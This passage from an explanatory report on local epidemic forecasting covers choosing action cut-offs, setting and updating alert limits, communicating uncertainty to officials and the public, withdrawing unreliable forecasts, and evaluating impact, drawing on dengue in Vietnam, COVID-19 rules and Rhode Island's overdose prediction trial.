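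Claims about D-MOSS need the same caution. HR Wallingford, a company that helped develop the system, quotes a Vietnamese user who says it has helped reduce dengue cases and deaths. Dengue did fall in 2020 and 2021, but pandemic restrictions also kept people away from places where they might have been infected. By one estimate, these restrictions cut dengue in Vietnam by 34% between April and December 2020.

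### How sure to be before acting

A rule that uses a forecast needs a cut-off, the probability at which to act. In *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam*, Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues (2026) tested cut-offs of 25%, 50% and 75% on the forecasts D-MOSS issued for the 2020 dengue season. Higher cut-offs generally led to fewer false alarms but more missed outbreaks. The researchers suggest low cut-offs for budgets and supplies, where being prepared matters most, and higher ones for targeted outbreak responses.

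One of the tests covered provinces where dengue was already rising before the season. The reported rates imply that, at a cut-off of 50%, the April forecasts caught seven of the nine months with unusually high dengue and raised ten false alarms in the other 41. Whether these alerts are worth following depends on how much an unprepared outbreak costs compared with acting. If acting in time prevents the whole loss, following the alerts would have been cheaper than never acting as long as an unprepared outbreak cost at least 2.4 times as much as acting. Above 16.5 times, acting every month would have been cheaper than following the alerts. These figures are rough because there were only nine high months.

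The percentage of correct forecasts is a poor guide to choosing a cut-off. In another test, dengue was unusually high in only 18 of 285 cases, so a system that never issued an alert would have been right 94% of the time, which equals the best accuracy in the study.

Officials may gain little by waiting for the next forecast. In the D-MOSS tests, waiting from April to May made the forecasts slightly better at telling high months from ordinary ones, but it also made the probabilities less accurate and added some false alarms. Campbell and colleagues conclude that decisions based on the earlier forecast would mostly have been as well informed.

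### Forecast, current data or both

Forecasts give more time to prepare, but current data are easier to check and explain. Austin's rule could rely on current data because new admissions rise before intensive care fills up. Yang and colleagues rejected case counts because they depended on the amount of testing, and deaths because they came about three weeks too late. If no current measure gives enough warning for the action, the rule has to use a forecast.

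*“Climatic determinants” and simple thresholds for dengue early warning in Vietnam* (2026) recommends that the first warning sign should trigger only cheap steps that are worth taking even if no outbreak follows, such as checking for mosquito larvae. Stronger measures would follow once several signs point to an outbreak. This limits the harm from false alarms, which can otherwise lead health officers to ignore alerts.

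Reported cases alone should also be able to trigger the response. In June 2022, Vietnam had an exceptionally early dengue outbreak, probably because people had less immunity after the pandemic restrictions and different types of the virus were spreading. D-MOSS forecasts made one month ahead predicted the June peak correctly in only one province. A district that waited for a forecast before acting would have missed the start of the outbreak.

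### Starting, stopping and overriding

An alert that starts and stops at the same limit can keep switching on and off by chance alone. Suppose a small county averages seven admissions a week and issues an alert whenever it has more than seven. If admissions are independent, the alert will switch on or off about every second week, even though the epidemic hasn't changed.

Separate limits for starting and ending an alert largely prevent frequent switching. If the alert starts at 11 weekly admissions and ends at three, it will change only about once every 11 weeks while the true average stays at seven. However, it will respond more slowly to a real increase. When the true average doubles to 14, the county has an 82% chance of reaching 11 admissions in the first week, compared with a 97% chance of exceeding seven. The alert will also tend to last longer after admissions fall.

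In Zhejiang, China, officials used a different test for relaxing county risk ratings. *A practice of using five-colour chart to guide the control of COVID-19* describes a county score based on confirmed cases, the share of them infected locally and any clusters. The score could fall after three or seven days without a new case. This rule suits a place trying to eliminate a virus, but a US county that waited for a week without new flu cases would keep its measures until spring.

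Austin used the same limits for tightening and relaxing measures but kept each stage for at least two weeks. A minimum duration prevents rapid switching and gives people time to adjust, but it is dangerous when an epidemic is accelerating. If a city enters orange and admissions pass the red limit two days later, the city has to wait another 12 days to move to red. With admissions doubling every week, they would more than triple in that time. A safer rule would apply the minimum only to relaxing measures.

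Some alerts will be wrong for reasons that don't show up in the number that triggered them. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, an earlier study of Austin, warns that outbreaks in places such as nursing homes can trigger unnecessary lockdowns. If twenty admissions come from one nursing home, the agency should send help there rather than close restaurants across the city. The rule should therefore name a person who can override it and require that person to record the reason. After the season, the agency can check whether the overrides did better than the rule would have.

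The table shows one way to combine these choices for flu in one hospital region. The numbers are only examples, and each hospital would have to test its own against data from past seasons.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Early, cheap step | Ask nurses about extra shifts when the forecast gives at least a 25% chance that flu will pass 6% of emergency visits within two weeks |
| Costly step | Open the overflow ward when flu reaches 6% of visits, whatever the forecast |
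| Stopping | Close the ward after two weeks below 4%, unless the forecast shows a new rise |
| Minimum duration | Two weeks before closing the ward; none before opening it |
| Missing data | Telephone the hospitals; until they answer, keep the current measures |
| Override | The chief nurse, with a written reason |
| Review | Every August, and whenever bed capacity or the set of reporting hospitals changes |

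### Fitting local risk levels to the costs of mistakes

Many agencies publish risk levels such as "low" and "high" without explaining how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more surge. *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic* (Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield, 2023) includes that trade-off in the calculation of risk levels. It classifies US states and counties by whether weekly COVID-19 deaths will exceed one per 100,000 people three weeks later.

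Their method needs one number from officials, the weight w:

w = (net benefit of acting before a real surge) / (cost of acting needlessly)

Under the cost-loss rule, acting is then worthwhile when the chance of a surge, p, satisfies

p > 1/(1 + w)

An official who considers both mistakes equally bad sets w at 1 and acts when the chance is above 50%. If the official thinks a missed surge is twice as bad as a false alarm, w is 2 and the cut-off drops to 33%. Bilinski and colleagues call this preference "better safe than sorry". Under the opposite preference, "don't cry wolf", w is 0.5 and the cut-off is 67%. In the earlier hospital example, where the cut-off was 25%, w was 3.

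The same county can therefore be at high risk for one purpose and not for another, so a single public risk level can't serve both purposes. With a 40% chance of a surge, the county might hand out free tests, for which w is 2 or more, but leave businesses open because a needless closure would do so much harm.

Gerding and colleagues object that the method does not make clear where the costs come from or how they depend on particular policies. The three preferences are therefore of limited use to an official, who still has to work out w for each action. But even a rough estimate of w lets people argue openly about how cautious to be, which they can't do when a committee has simply picked a limit.

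### When limits go out of date

Bilinski and colleagues also tested a limit that was never updated. A limit of five weekly admissions per 100,000 people predicted high COVID-19 mortality with over 90% accuracy for states and 75% for counties in three of the quarters studied. In the second and third quarters of 2022, it was right less than half the time. By then the Omicron variant was dominant and more people had immunity, so the same number of admissions led to fewer deaths and the limit produced many false alarms.

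To fix this, they recalculated the limits every week from the most recent weeks for which the later deaths were known. For states, from January to September 2022, the updated limits were right 77–83% of the time, compared with 45–68% for fixed limits on cases, admissions and occupied beds. Updating them only once a quarter worked nearly as well. Using just admissions and current mortality worked about as well as adding cases and occupied beds, so a health department could collect less data.

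Updating improved accuracy over CDC's risk levels at the time by 12 percentage points for states but only 6 for counties. The researchers weighted their results by population, so the figures are weak evidence about small counties.

Updating the limits can't keep up with every change. Deaths come weeks after admissions, so at least three weeks pass before the calculation includes any outcomes from a new variant. In simulations with very sharp waves, updated limits did worse than fixed ones. Bilinski and colleagues describe their measure as a fire alarm for a surge that has already begun, and say that officials facing an unusually lethal variant may need to act before the data show its effects.

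An agency can notice an outdated limit by recording what follows each alert. In Austin, the share of COVID-19 hospital patients who were in intensive care fell from 45% in March 2020 to 30% in August. The same number of hospital patients then needed a third fewer intensive care beds, which would have justified a higher limit. The loss of 131 beds in October was a reason for a lower one.

Changing a limit can reduce public trust, especially if people suspect that officials are moving it to get the answer they want. Austin's leaders waited until admissions had begun to rise before announcing the lower limits, but still announced them well before the city reached them. Fixed review dates would make such changes look less arbitrary, because everyone would know when to expect them.

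Governments can abolish the areas that forecasts were built for. Vietnam abolished its district level of government in 2025. The Oxford University Clinical Research Unit in Vietnam (OUCRU (2026)) reports that a team in Ho Chi Minh City that had built weekly dengue forecasts for districts now has to adapt them to communes. Communes are smaller, so each forecast will be based on fewer cases.

### Neighbouring areas under different rules

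Any local threshold can put similar neighbouring areas in different categories. CDC's COVID-19 Community Levels, for example, combined each county's case count with hospital data for its whole Health Service Area. A county with at least 200 weekly cases per 100,000 people was rated high risk if admissions reached 10 per 100,000. A county with fewer cases was rated high risk only if admissions reached 20 per 100,000 or COVID-19 patients filled at least 15% of hospital beds.

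Suppose two counties share a hospital catchment with 12 admissions per 100,000 and COVID-19 patients in 8% of beds. One county has 210 cases per 100,000 and the other 190. Only the first is classed as high risk, although their patients go to the same hospitals and the gap in cases could come from differences in testing. If the first county closes its restaurants, some of its residents will drive to restaurants in the second.

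Covid Act Now, a non-profit group that published local risk levels, responded to this problem by adding figures for 384 metropolitan areas. Dawid (2021) reports in *How Widespread Is the Coronavirus in Your Metro Area?* that the group did this because COVID-19 spreads across county lines. Shared regions work best for measures that people can avoid by travelling, such as restaurant closures. Each county can use its own data to set rules for care-home visits without much effect on its neighbours.

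Scoring areas relative to each other can also lower an area's score without the area becoming any safer. In Zhejiang, the county with the most confirmed cases got the full 50 points for that part of the score, and the other counties got points in proportion. If cases doubled in the worst county and stayed the same everywhere else, the other counties would lose half of these points.

### When resources follow the data instead of the need

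Places with good data can get more help than places with greater need. Suppose two counties each have 100 people who need treatment, but one reports 90 of them and the other reports 50. A rule that allocates supplies in proportion to reported cases gives the first county 64% of them. A forecast trained on the same reports will repeat the error, and it can still look accurate because evaluators score it against the reported figures.

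Admissions data can mislead in a similar way because they usually record the hospital's location, not the patient's. A county without a hospital may have no admissions even during a severe outbreak, so a rule based on the county's own count would never trigger. Counting admissions across the whole hospital catchment solves this. Officials should also avoid reading "no estimate" as "low risk", because that would overlook small counties with too few cases to model.

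In Vietnam, errors in dengue forecasts could affect which provinces get help. The national epidemiology institute says in HR Wallingford's *Dengue forecasting MOdel Satellite-based System* that the forecasts help it prioritize areas and avoid wasting resources on provinces with low predicted cases. In the tests for 2020, false alarms clustered in the south, while the forecasts missed high dengue in the provinces of Son La and Kon Tum. If officials had followed the forecasts alone, they would have sent extra resources to southern provinces that turned out not to need them, and none to Son La and Kon Tum.

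As a safeguard, an agency can hold back part of the supply for places where reports from clinics contradict the forecast. It can also set a condition for the worst-off groups as well as for the average. California did this by adding a health equity measure to the Blueprint, so that the state considered test results in a county's most disadvantaged neighbourhoods when deciding whether the county could reopen further. An agency can also compare each area's share of supplies with its share of later hospital patients and deaths, counted by where people live. If the same county gets too small a share season after season, the rule is probably relying on poor data from that county.

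## Communicating local forecasts to officials and the public

An accurate local forecast can still lead to a bad decision if readers don't know which area, week or measure it refers to, or how far off it may be.

### What a forecast statement should contain

Suppose a health department has a flu forecast for an invented place, Marsh County. A poor way to report it would be:

> Flu cases in the area are predicted to surge to 5% in the next two weeks.

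A better statement of the same forecast would be:

> **Marsh County flu forecast, Wednesday 9 December 2026.** In the week ending 5 December, flu caused 4.1% of visits to the county's emergency departments. For the week ending 19 December, we expect about 5%, with an 80% chance that it will be between 3.5% and 7.5%. There is about a 30% chance that it will pass 6%, the level at which hospitals open overflow wards. Over the past two winters, 42 of 60 such ranges contained the outcome. In 13 of the other 18 cases, the outcome was above the range. One of the three hospitals has not reported since 30 November, so the figures may change. Hospitals should ask nurses about extra shifts now, but they do not need to open overflow wards yet.

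Each part prevents a particular mistake.

| Part | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Area | A hospital that serves three counties plans as if the forecast covered all its patients |
| Measure | Readers think 5% of residents will be ill, or that 5% of flu tests will be positive |
| Date | Someone uses the forecast after a newer one has replaced it |
| Horizon, as a calendar week | Readers count "two weeks ahead" from different starting points |
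| Central value | Readers take the upper end of the range as the expected figure |
| Interval and its probability | A hospital plans for exactly 5% |
| Past record | Readers trust an 80% range that has contained only 70% of outcomes |
| Known data problems | Readers mistake a gap in reporting for a change in flu |
| Decision | Nobody knows whether 5% calls for action |

Past outcomes were above the forecast range 13 times in 60, or 22% of the time, instead of the expected 10%. The stated 30% chance of passing 6% is therefore probably too low. The forecasters should correct this before publishing, but if they can't, the hospital can at least see from the record that the risk is probably understated.

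Many readers will want something shorter. An Icelandic official told Christen and colleagues that decision-makers often ask whether things will be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". The department could open with a sentence that answers this question, such as "Flu in Marsh County will probably be slightly worse in two weeks and could nearly double", and put the full statement below it.

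### What CDC's trend categories mean

CDC's local trend map labels each area by the probability that Rt is above 1. The label is "growing" if that probability is above 90%, "likely growing" from 75% to 90%, "not changing" from 25% to 75%, "likely declining" from 10% to 25%, and "declining" below 10%.

The labels show the direction of the epidemic and how sure CDC is of it, but not how fast infections are growing. The table gives four invented estimates for flu, assuming the uncertainty in Rt follows a bell curve.

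| Estimated Rt | Standard error | Probability of growth | Label | Weekly growth if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.01 | 98% | Growing | About 4% |
| 1.10 | 0.20 | 69% | Not changing | About 20% |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 50% | Not changing | None |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 50% | Not changing | None, but a rapid rise or fall is possible |

"Not changing" can therefore mean either that infections are steady or that CDC can't tell whether they are rising or falling. "Steady or uncertain" would be a more accurate label. An official can tell the two apart by looking at the range around Rt.

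Estimates for small areas are less certain, so an outbreak there has to grow faster to get the same label. With a standard error of 0.05, Rt has to reach about 1.06 for an area to be labelled "growing", which for flu means growth of about 13% a week. With a standard error of 0.2, Rt has to reach about 1.26, or growth of more than 50% a week. A county could therefore have a serious outbreak and still be labelled "likely growing".

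The labels also don't show how much illness there is. CDC warns that they "indicate direction only" and puts each area's percentage of emergency visits in a box on the map. The label can be most misleading just after infections peak, when Rt has fallen below 1. The label may already be "declining", but hospitals have yet to admit people infected at the peak, and wards may keep filling for a week or more.

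### "Predicting" surges in the press

Flu can be growing while its level is still low, as in Missouri in October 2026. CDC put the probability that flu was growing there at over 99%. Halliburton also reports that hospitals across the whole state admitted 34 people with flu in the first week of that month. If admissions grew by 20% a week, they would reach about 70 a week after a month, which is still few for a state of about six million people.

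The headline on that story was that CDC had launched a tracker "to predict local outbreaks", and WSB-TV's was that CDC "can now predict flu surges earlier than ever". But the probabilities in the Missouri story all describe whether infections were growing at the time. CDC claimed in both stories that the tool identifies peaks earlier than previous methods. Identifying a peak early is useful mainly for deciding when to wind down a response, and it isn't the same as predicting the start of a surge.

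The headlines do have some basis, since emergency department visits rise several days after infections do. Some of the wording may also have come from CDC. The WSB-TV article ends with an offer of interviews with the agency's director about "the forecasting tool", which reads like part of a press release.

"Surge" is a confusing word because it can mean rapid growth or a high level. In mid-October, Rivers described an "early season surge" in the South and West, where flu caused 1.0% of emergency visits. That was about six weeks ahead of the previous year, but still a small share. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) called flu activity low at the start of October, and in mid-November CDC said it was increasing in many parts of the country but still low. A headline such as "Flu is rising early but is still uncommon" would have given readers both the trend and the level.

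San Diego County's *Respiratory Virus Surveillance Report* (2026) shows level and trend on separate scales, from "very low" to "very high" and from "increasing" to "decreasing". Separating them is clearer, but combining diseases into one overall trend can hide a change in one of them. In the 22 October report, the overall trend for respiratory illness was "stable", although flu was rising and COVID-19 was declining. Over the latest week, the share of flu tests that were positive had risen from 8.3% to 10.5%, and flu admissions from 66 to 85.

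### How the public reads forecast charts

Most forecasts reach people as charts. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) examined 48 displays of COVID-19 forecasts and found that 60% showed uncertainty with intervals, 29% with several models or scenarios, and 10% in words.

People trust forecasts shown as intervals, sometimes too much. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, ran three online experiments with 1,299 US residents. In one, 200 people rated their trust, from 0 to 100, in charts showing real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths as a single line, a 95% interval or two to 15 model lines. They rated the interval about 20 points higher than nine model lines. Trust in the charts with several lines rose with the number of lines but levelled off at six to nine.

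The same people said whether they thought deaths would rise, fall or stay the same. Deaths fell by 32% over the next two weeks, but people who saw the interval were among the least likely to predict a fall. Few of them said they were unsure. In another experiment, 800 people saw the same interval with different labels. Their trust remained high when the interval was labeled 50% or even 25%, so many probably paid little attention to the number.

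These results don't prove that several lines are better than an interval. Everyone in the first experiment judged the same two weeks, so any chart that happened to suggest a fall did well. Charts with four lines did no better than the interval, while those with five did best. The choice of models probably mattered as much as the number of lines, so an agency could steer its readers by choosing which models to show.

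*Striking a Balance* (2024) used forecasts from five weeks of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, without naming the disease to participants. A computer sorted the forecasts (up to 44) into eight groups and showed one line from each. Participants then clicked on the chart where they expected deaths to be in four weeks. Their average error was 16% smaller with the eight lines than with every line shown, and about 19% smaller than with an interval. They were also less surprised by the outcome, and their trust was about the same.

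The comparison between the eight-line chart and the interval is weaker than it looks, because the researchers added the eight-line chart seven weeks after the others and the people who saw it were on average about nine years younger. A second experiment, with 389 people, narrowly confirmed the chart's advantage over showing every line, but it didn't include the interval. The forecasts also matched the outcome well in only one of the five weeks, which favours a chart that keeps the unusual forecasts visible.

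The newest experiments used climate forecasts, but they are a useful warning for hospitals that plan around the high end of an epidemic forecast. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, showed 440 people either intervals or separate model lines. Those shown intervals were more likely to assume that the forecasts followed a bell curve, and they chose a lower figure as the realistic upper limit. In a second experiment, with 796 people, making the outlying lines fainter could also lower the limit people chose, even though nearly everyone could see those lines. A department that wants hospitals to prepare for 7.5% should print that number instead of relying on the edge of a shaded band.

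Readers also need help when forecasts disagree. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 500 people each. Many people averaged the competing forecasts by eye, but others used only one. If the county and state forecasts disagree, the department should explain which one it is using and why.

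The measure on a chart's vertical axis can affect perceived risk more than how the chart shows uncertainty. In October 2020, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues had 1,200 Californians rate their COVID-19 risk before and after seeing one of 16 charts (*Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, 2022). Charts of total deaths to date raised the ratings by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, while charts of weekly deaths barely changed them. Weekly deaths were falling at the time, which a running total cannot show. Weekly figures are therefore better for showing whether an epidemic is getting worse.

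### What officials make of forecasts

These COVID-19 and climate experiments tested members of the public. Officials see forecasts more often and can ask the modellers questions, so they may read the charts differently. The evidence about officials comes mostly from surveys and modellers' experience.

Australian modellers sent governments and health committees 152 weekly reports during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes the risk that readers will mistake the edges of an interval for possible courses of the epidemic. Drawing a few of the simulated epidemics on top of the interval helped to prevent this mistake. The modellers learned this by talking to people who used the reports, but they did not have the capacity to test it formally.

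The problem is clearest near a peak. Suppose flu could follow one of three equally likely courses, each peaking at 10% of emergency visits but in a different week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 6% | 10% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Middle peak | 2% | 6% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Late peak | 1% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| Median | 2% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 2% |

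The median forecast never rises above 6%, although flu is certain to reach 10%. A hospital that staffed for 6% would be short of nurses whichever course the epidemic took. The forecast should therefore include a separate estimate of the peak's height and timing.

Officials also differ in how much they want to know about uncertainty. In the survey by Christen and colleagues, 72% of respondents in high-income countries said that stating the uncertainty explicitly gave them more confidence in a forecast, compared with 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. The groups had only 13 to 35 people each, and the survey measured what respondents said they valued but didn't test whether they understood it. In every income group, respondents received scientific papers more often than they wanted and would have liked more graphs and policy briefs.

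Many respondents valued talking to the forecasters. A county could hold a ten-minute call with them after each weekly forecast, and the hospital could use the call to report any change in how it records flu. Lutz and colleagues recommend starting such conversations before an emergency.

### Words or numbers?

One person interviewed by Christen and colleagues found phrases such as "high certainty" more intuitive than statistics. But people disagree about what such words mean. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries interpreted the probability terms used in climate reports. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Adding numerical ranges next to the words reduced the gap.

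Someone who sees "likely growing" on CDC's map may therefore think of a 60% chance when CDC means at least 75%. People can misread numbers too. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues cite a study in which about 18% of college-educated people couldn't pick the largest risk out of 1%, 5% and 10%. Giving both words and numbers is safest, for example "likely growing (77%)". A frequency can also help, such as "in about three out of ten situations like this, flu would pass 6%".

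### Problems with detailed maps

A detailed map can make local estimates look more precise than they are. For example, the seven Missouri counties around Jefferson City share a single estimate, a 77% probability of flu growth. If a map colours each county separately, a resident of Osage County may think the figure comes from Osage's own data. Drawing only the outer border of the group would prevent this.

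Small areas also tend to have the most extreme colours on a map. Suppose flu causes 4% of emergency visits in every county. By chance alone, counties with 150 visits a week will mostly report between 1% and 7%, while counties with 5,000 will mostly report between about 3.5% and 4.5%. The palest and darkest counties will therefore nearly all be small ones.

Partial pooling removes much of this noise but makes neighbouring areas look more alike. Luz and Masoodian (2022), in *Temporal and Spatial Elements in Interactive Epidemiological Maps*, warn that maps can show false clusters because nearby places tend to have similar values, and that arbitrary borders can hide real ones. When a model also shares data between neighbours, five adjacent counties in the same colour are much weaker evidence of a regional outbreak than they would be if each had been estimated separately.

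Colour steps can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. On CDC's scale, an area with a 74% probability of growth gets a different label from one with 76%, but the same label as one with 26%, where infections are probably falling. Showing the probability when a reader selects an area helps, but many people will look only at the colours.

Readers may assume that blank areas on a map are safe, especially if those areas are white or pale grey and low values are also shown in pale colours. Stripes and the words "no estimate" make this mistake less likely. Where possible, the map should also explain why there is no estimate and refer people to the state figure.

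Hiding small counts to protect privacy doesn't work if readers can calculate them. If a map shows that flu caused 2% of visits in a county and another page gives the total as 150, there were three flu patients. Similarly, if a region had 60 patients and two of its three counties had 25 and 28, the third must have had seven. The department has to hide a second county's figure or publish only the regional one. In a very small town, people may be able to guess who the patients were.

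### Reporting guidelines

Forecasters have a checklist for describing their work, called EPIFORGE 2020, which an international group of researchers published in 2021. Its 19 items ask forecasters, among other things, to:

- state whether they made the forecast in real time or afterwards, using past data
- give the source of the data and explain how they processed it
- share the data and code, or explain why they can't
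- justify the horizon and the way they measured accuracy
- compare the forecast with a simple alternative where possible
- explain the results and their uncertainty in non-technical language
- describe weaknesses in the data and methods

The first of these is especially important for small areas, where late reports and corrections matter most.

The checklist is for research papers, so it is too long for a weekly bulletin. A health department could publish the full answers once a season and link to them from each forecast. The checklist also doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so a forecast can satisfy every item and still be too poor to use, though readers will be able to find that out.

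Users of CDC's FluSight and the Flu MetroCast Hub can look up past flu forecasts and check how accurate they were, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

### When to withdraw a forecast

CDC stopped posting the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's case forecasts in December 2021. By then, the forecasts' 95% intervals had contained fewer than half of outcomes while cases were rising in major waves. The Hub's combined forecast still beat the no-change baseline in rising phases, so CDC would have had a reason to keep posting the forecast if the only test had been whether it was better than a simple alternative.

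But readers of a public website see a range marked "95%", not a comparison of scores, and assume that the outcome will almost certainly fall inside it. When fewer than half of outcomes do, the forecast gives false reassurance just as cases are rising. Withdrawing it was reasonable, though much wider intervals might have been an alternative.

CDC could continue forecasting other measures because those forecasts were more reliable. Teams were still submitting death forecasts to the Hub in October 2022. A local agency can also withdraw only its unreliable forecasts. For example, it could drop the three-week forecast but keep the one-week forecast, or withdraw the forecast only for a county whose main hospital has stopped reporting.

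An agency should decide in advance what would make it withdraw a forecast. One possible rule for a single county is to stop after two 95% intervals in a row miss the outcome. If the intervals are well calibrated and misses are independent, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 7% of 30-week seasons. But the rule is slow to catch a failing forecast. If coverage falls to 50%, two misses in a row will take six weeks on average, and the surge may be over by then.

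A hub that covers many areas can react sooner. If it forecasts for 100 counties, about five should have outcomes outside their 95% intervals in a normal week. Forecasts for areas that surge together will sometimes miss together, but if 40 counties fall outside, something is wrong. The hub could then put a warning on all its forecasts that same week, including those for counties the surge hasn't reached yet.

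Agencies can't run even this check until they know the outcome. They can act sooner when the problem is in the data, such as when a hospital stops reporting or doctors change how they test for flu.

Withdrawing a forecast creates problems for anyone who relies on it, as in the 2022–23 flu season, when CDC published no forecasts until January. The agency should therefore explain why it withdrew the forecast and show the latest reported figures instead. It should also tell hospitals directly, so that they can switch to a rule based on current data. Forecasters should keep making and scoring the forecasts privately so that they can tell when the forecasts are good enough to publish again.

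## Testing whether local predictions improve health

An accurate forecast improves health only if people see it and act differently because of it, and the new action works better than the old one. Suppose a health department issues 100 correct warnings. Hospitals read 80 of them and change their plans after 20, and the new plan helps patients in ten cases. All 100 warnings would still count as successes in an accuracy score. To find out whether forecasts help, evaluators have to compare places that had them with similar places that didn't.

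### When a good response makes the forecast look wrong

An effective response can also make a forecast look less accurate than it was. Suppose a forecast gives each of ten towns an 80% chance of a dengue outbreak, and all ten remove standing water. The table shows how many outbreaks to expect in three situations.

| Forecast chance | True chance if nobody acts | Share of outbreaks the response prevents | Outbreaks in ten towns |
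|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Half | 4 |
| 80% | 40% | None | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | None | 8 |

Four outbreaks are too few to tell whether a good forecast led to an effective response or a bad forecast led to a useless one. The forecast looks most accurate when the response fails, because an effective response prevents some of the cases it predicted.

*Validation of the Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks* (Benitez-Valladares, Kroeger and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2017 results from 11 of the 20 Mexican health districts that used a dengue warning system based on data on cases, weather and mosquitoes. Nine had alarms but no outbreak afterwards. The early response may have prevented outbreaks there, or the alarms may have been false. The researchers chose the 11 districts deliberately instead of at random, and they had no similar districts that ignored the alarms for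 comparison, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

One solution is to make forecasts for some places but not share them there. Evaluators can then compare those forecasts with what happened when no one acted on them.

When hospitals use a flu forecast to plan staffing, their decisions, such as opening an overflow ward, hardly change how many people catch flu. Comparing the forecast with later case counts is therefore still a fair test of its accuracy, but it can't show whether the forecast helped. Evaluators would have to measure things that better staffing could change, such as cancelled operations or how long patients wait for a bed.

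### Rhode Island's overdose trial

The PROVIDENT trial in Rhode Island tested whether neighbourhood predictions could reduce drug overdoses. The state's overdose death rate rose from 29.4 per 100,000 people in 2016 to 33.9 in 2020. Health departments usually send help to places with many past overdoses, but the arrival of fentanyl and other strong synthetic opioids can change where people are most at risk.

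Researchers randomized the state's 39 cities and towns. In the intervention arm, community organizations received predictions of which neighbourhoods would have the highest risk of overdose deaths over the next six months. The comparison arm continued to receive overdose prevention services and ordinary surveillance reports, but no predictions. *Preventing Overdose Using Information and Data From the Environment (PROVIDENT)*, trials.co's copy of the trial's registry entry from February 2023, lists the services planned in both arms, including street outreach, treatment for opioid addiction and naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Because both arms planned to offer these services, the trial tested whether predictions improve their use, not whether the services work.

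The neighbourhoods were census block groups, which have roughly 600 to 3,000 residents each. Rhode Island has 809 populated block groups. Half of them had at most one overdose death in four and a half years, so a model trained only on a neighbourhood's own deaths would have had almost nothing to learn from.

The researchers therefore trained one model on all the neighbourhoods and added data such as ambulance calls for non-fatal overdoses, prescriptions for opioid painkillers and for the addiction treatment buprenorphine, census figures and the location of services. The final model combined two methods. One builds many small decision trees in sequence, like the model Kim and colleagues used for flu. The other, called a super learner, runs several methods and weights them by how well they predict data held back from training. The decision trees got 92% of the weight in the final model.

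The six-month horizon gave organizations time to change where they worked. The researchers and the state health department agreed in advance that the model had to pick 20% of neighbourhoods, about as many as the organizations could prioritize, and that these had to contain at least 40% of the state's overdose deaths in the following six months. The model also had to pick at least one neighbourhood in every municipality, which spread attention more evenly but could leave out neighbourhoods with more deaths.

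### How well the model chose neighbourhoods

The table shows the percentage of overdose deaths that occurred in neighbourhoods chosen using the model and in those chosen because they had the most deaths in the past. Both selections include at least one neighbourhood per municipality.

| Period | Model | Past deaths |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2019 (test) | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| January–June 2020 (test) | 43.3% | 32.1% |
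| July–December 2020 (validation) | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| January–June 2021 (validation) | 45.7% | 36.0% |

The combined model averaged 40.2% across the two test periods, just above the 40% target, but fell below it in one of them. The decision trees alone averaged 39.5% and would have missed the target, although they did slightly better than the combined model in the validation periods. The two models were therefore about equally good, even though only one met the target.

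The predictions' advantage over past deaths matters more for judging the trial. It averaged 7.9 percentage points in the validation periods. The state has about 370 deaths a year, so the neighbourhoods chosen by prediction would include about 29 more of them than those chosen by past deaths. If extra outreach prevented a fifth of the deaths in the neighbourhoods it reached, using the predictions would prevent about six more deaths a year, or 1.6% of the state's total. That would be worthwhile, but it is a small effect for a trial to detect.

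Many of the neighbourhoods at high risk also stayed the same. In *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services*, Skinner, Goedel and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's list of high-risk neighbourhoods through six updates. They found that 7.9% of neighbourhoods were always on the list and 73.4% were rarely or never on it. Outreach workers probably already knew the permanent ones. The model had most to add in the other 18.7%, which were listed in several periods but not consistently. Some of that movement may be noise, because deaths are rare in such small areas.

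### Did people use the predictions?

The organizations saw the predictions on an online map, except those for the comparison municipalities. In *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention* (2025), Skinner, Neill and colleagues counted clicks on the map. The table covers only neighbourhoods that the model had chosen as priorities. The last column compares the two arms after adjusting for past overdoses, poverty and other differences. A ratio above 1 means that users were more likely to click on a neighbourhood when they could see that it was a priority.

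| Period | Clicked, priority shown | Clicked, priority hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021–June 2022 | 91.6% | 52.2% | 1.67 (1.31–2.14) |
| June–November 2022 | 28.7% | 10.3% | 2.20 (1.00–4.86) |
| November 2022–July 2023 | 61.1% | 43.3% | 1.29 (0.93–1.78) |
| July–December 2023 | 54.2% | 22.7% | 2.41 (1.50–3.86) |
| December 2023–July 2024 | 31.5% | 32.9% | 0.97 (0.67–1.42) |

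The predictions attracted attention at first, but by the last period, showing them made no visible difference to where people clicked. Clicks are an imperfect measure of use because a worker could see the highlighted neighbourhoods without clicking on any, or click on one and never go there. The 36 users clicked on 630 neighbourhoods but submitted assessments or plans for only 84.

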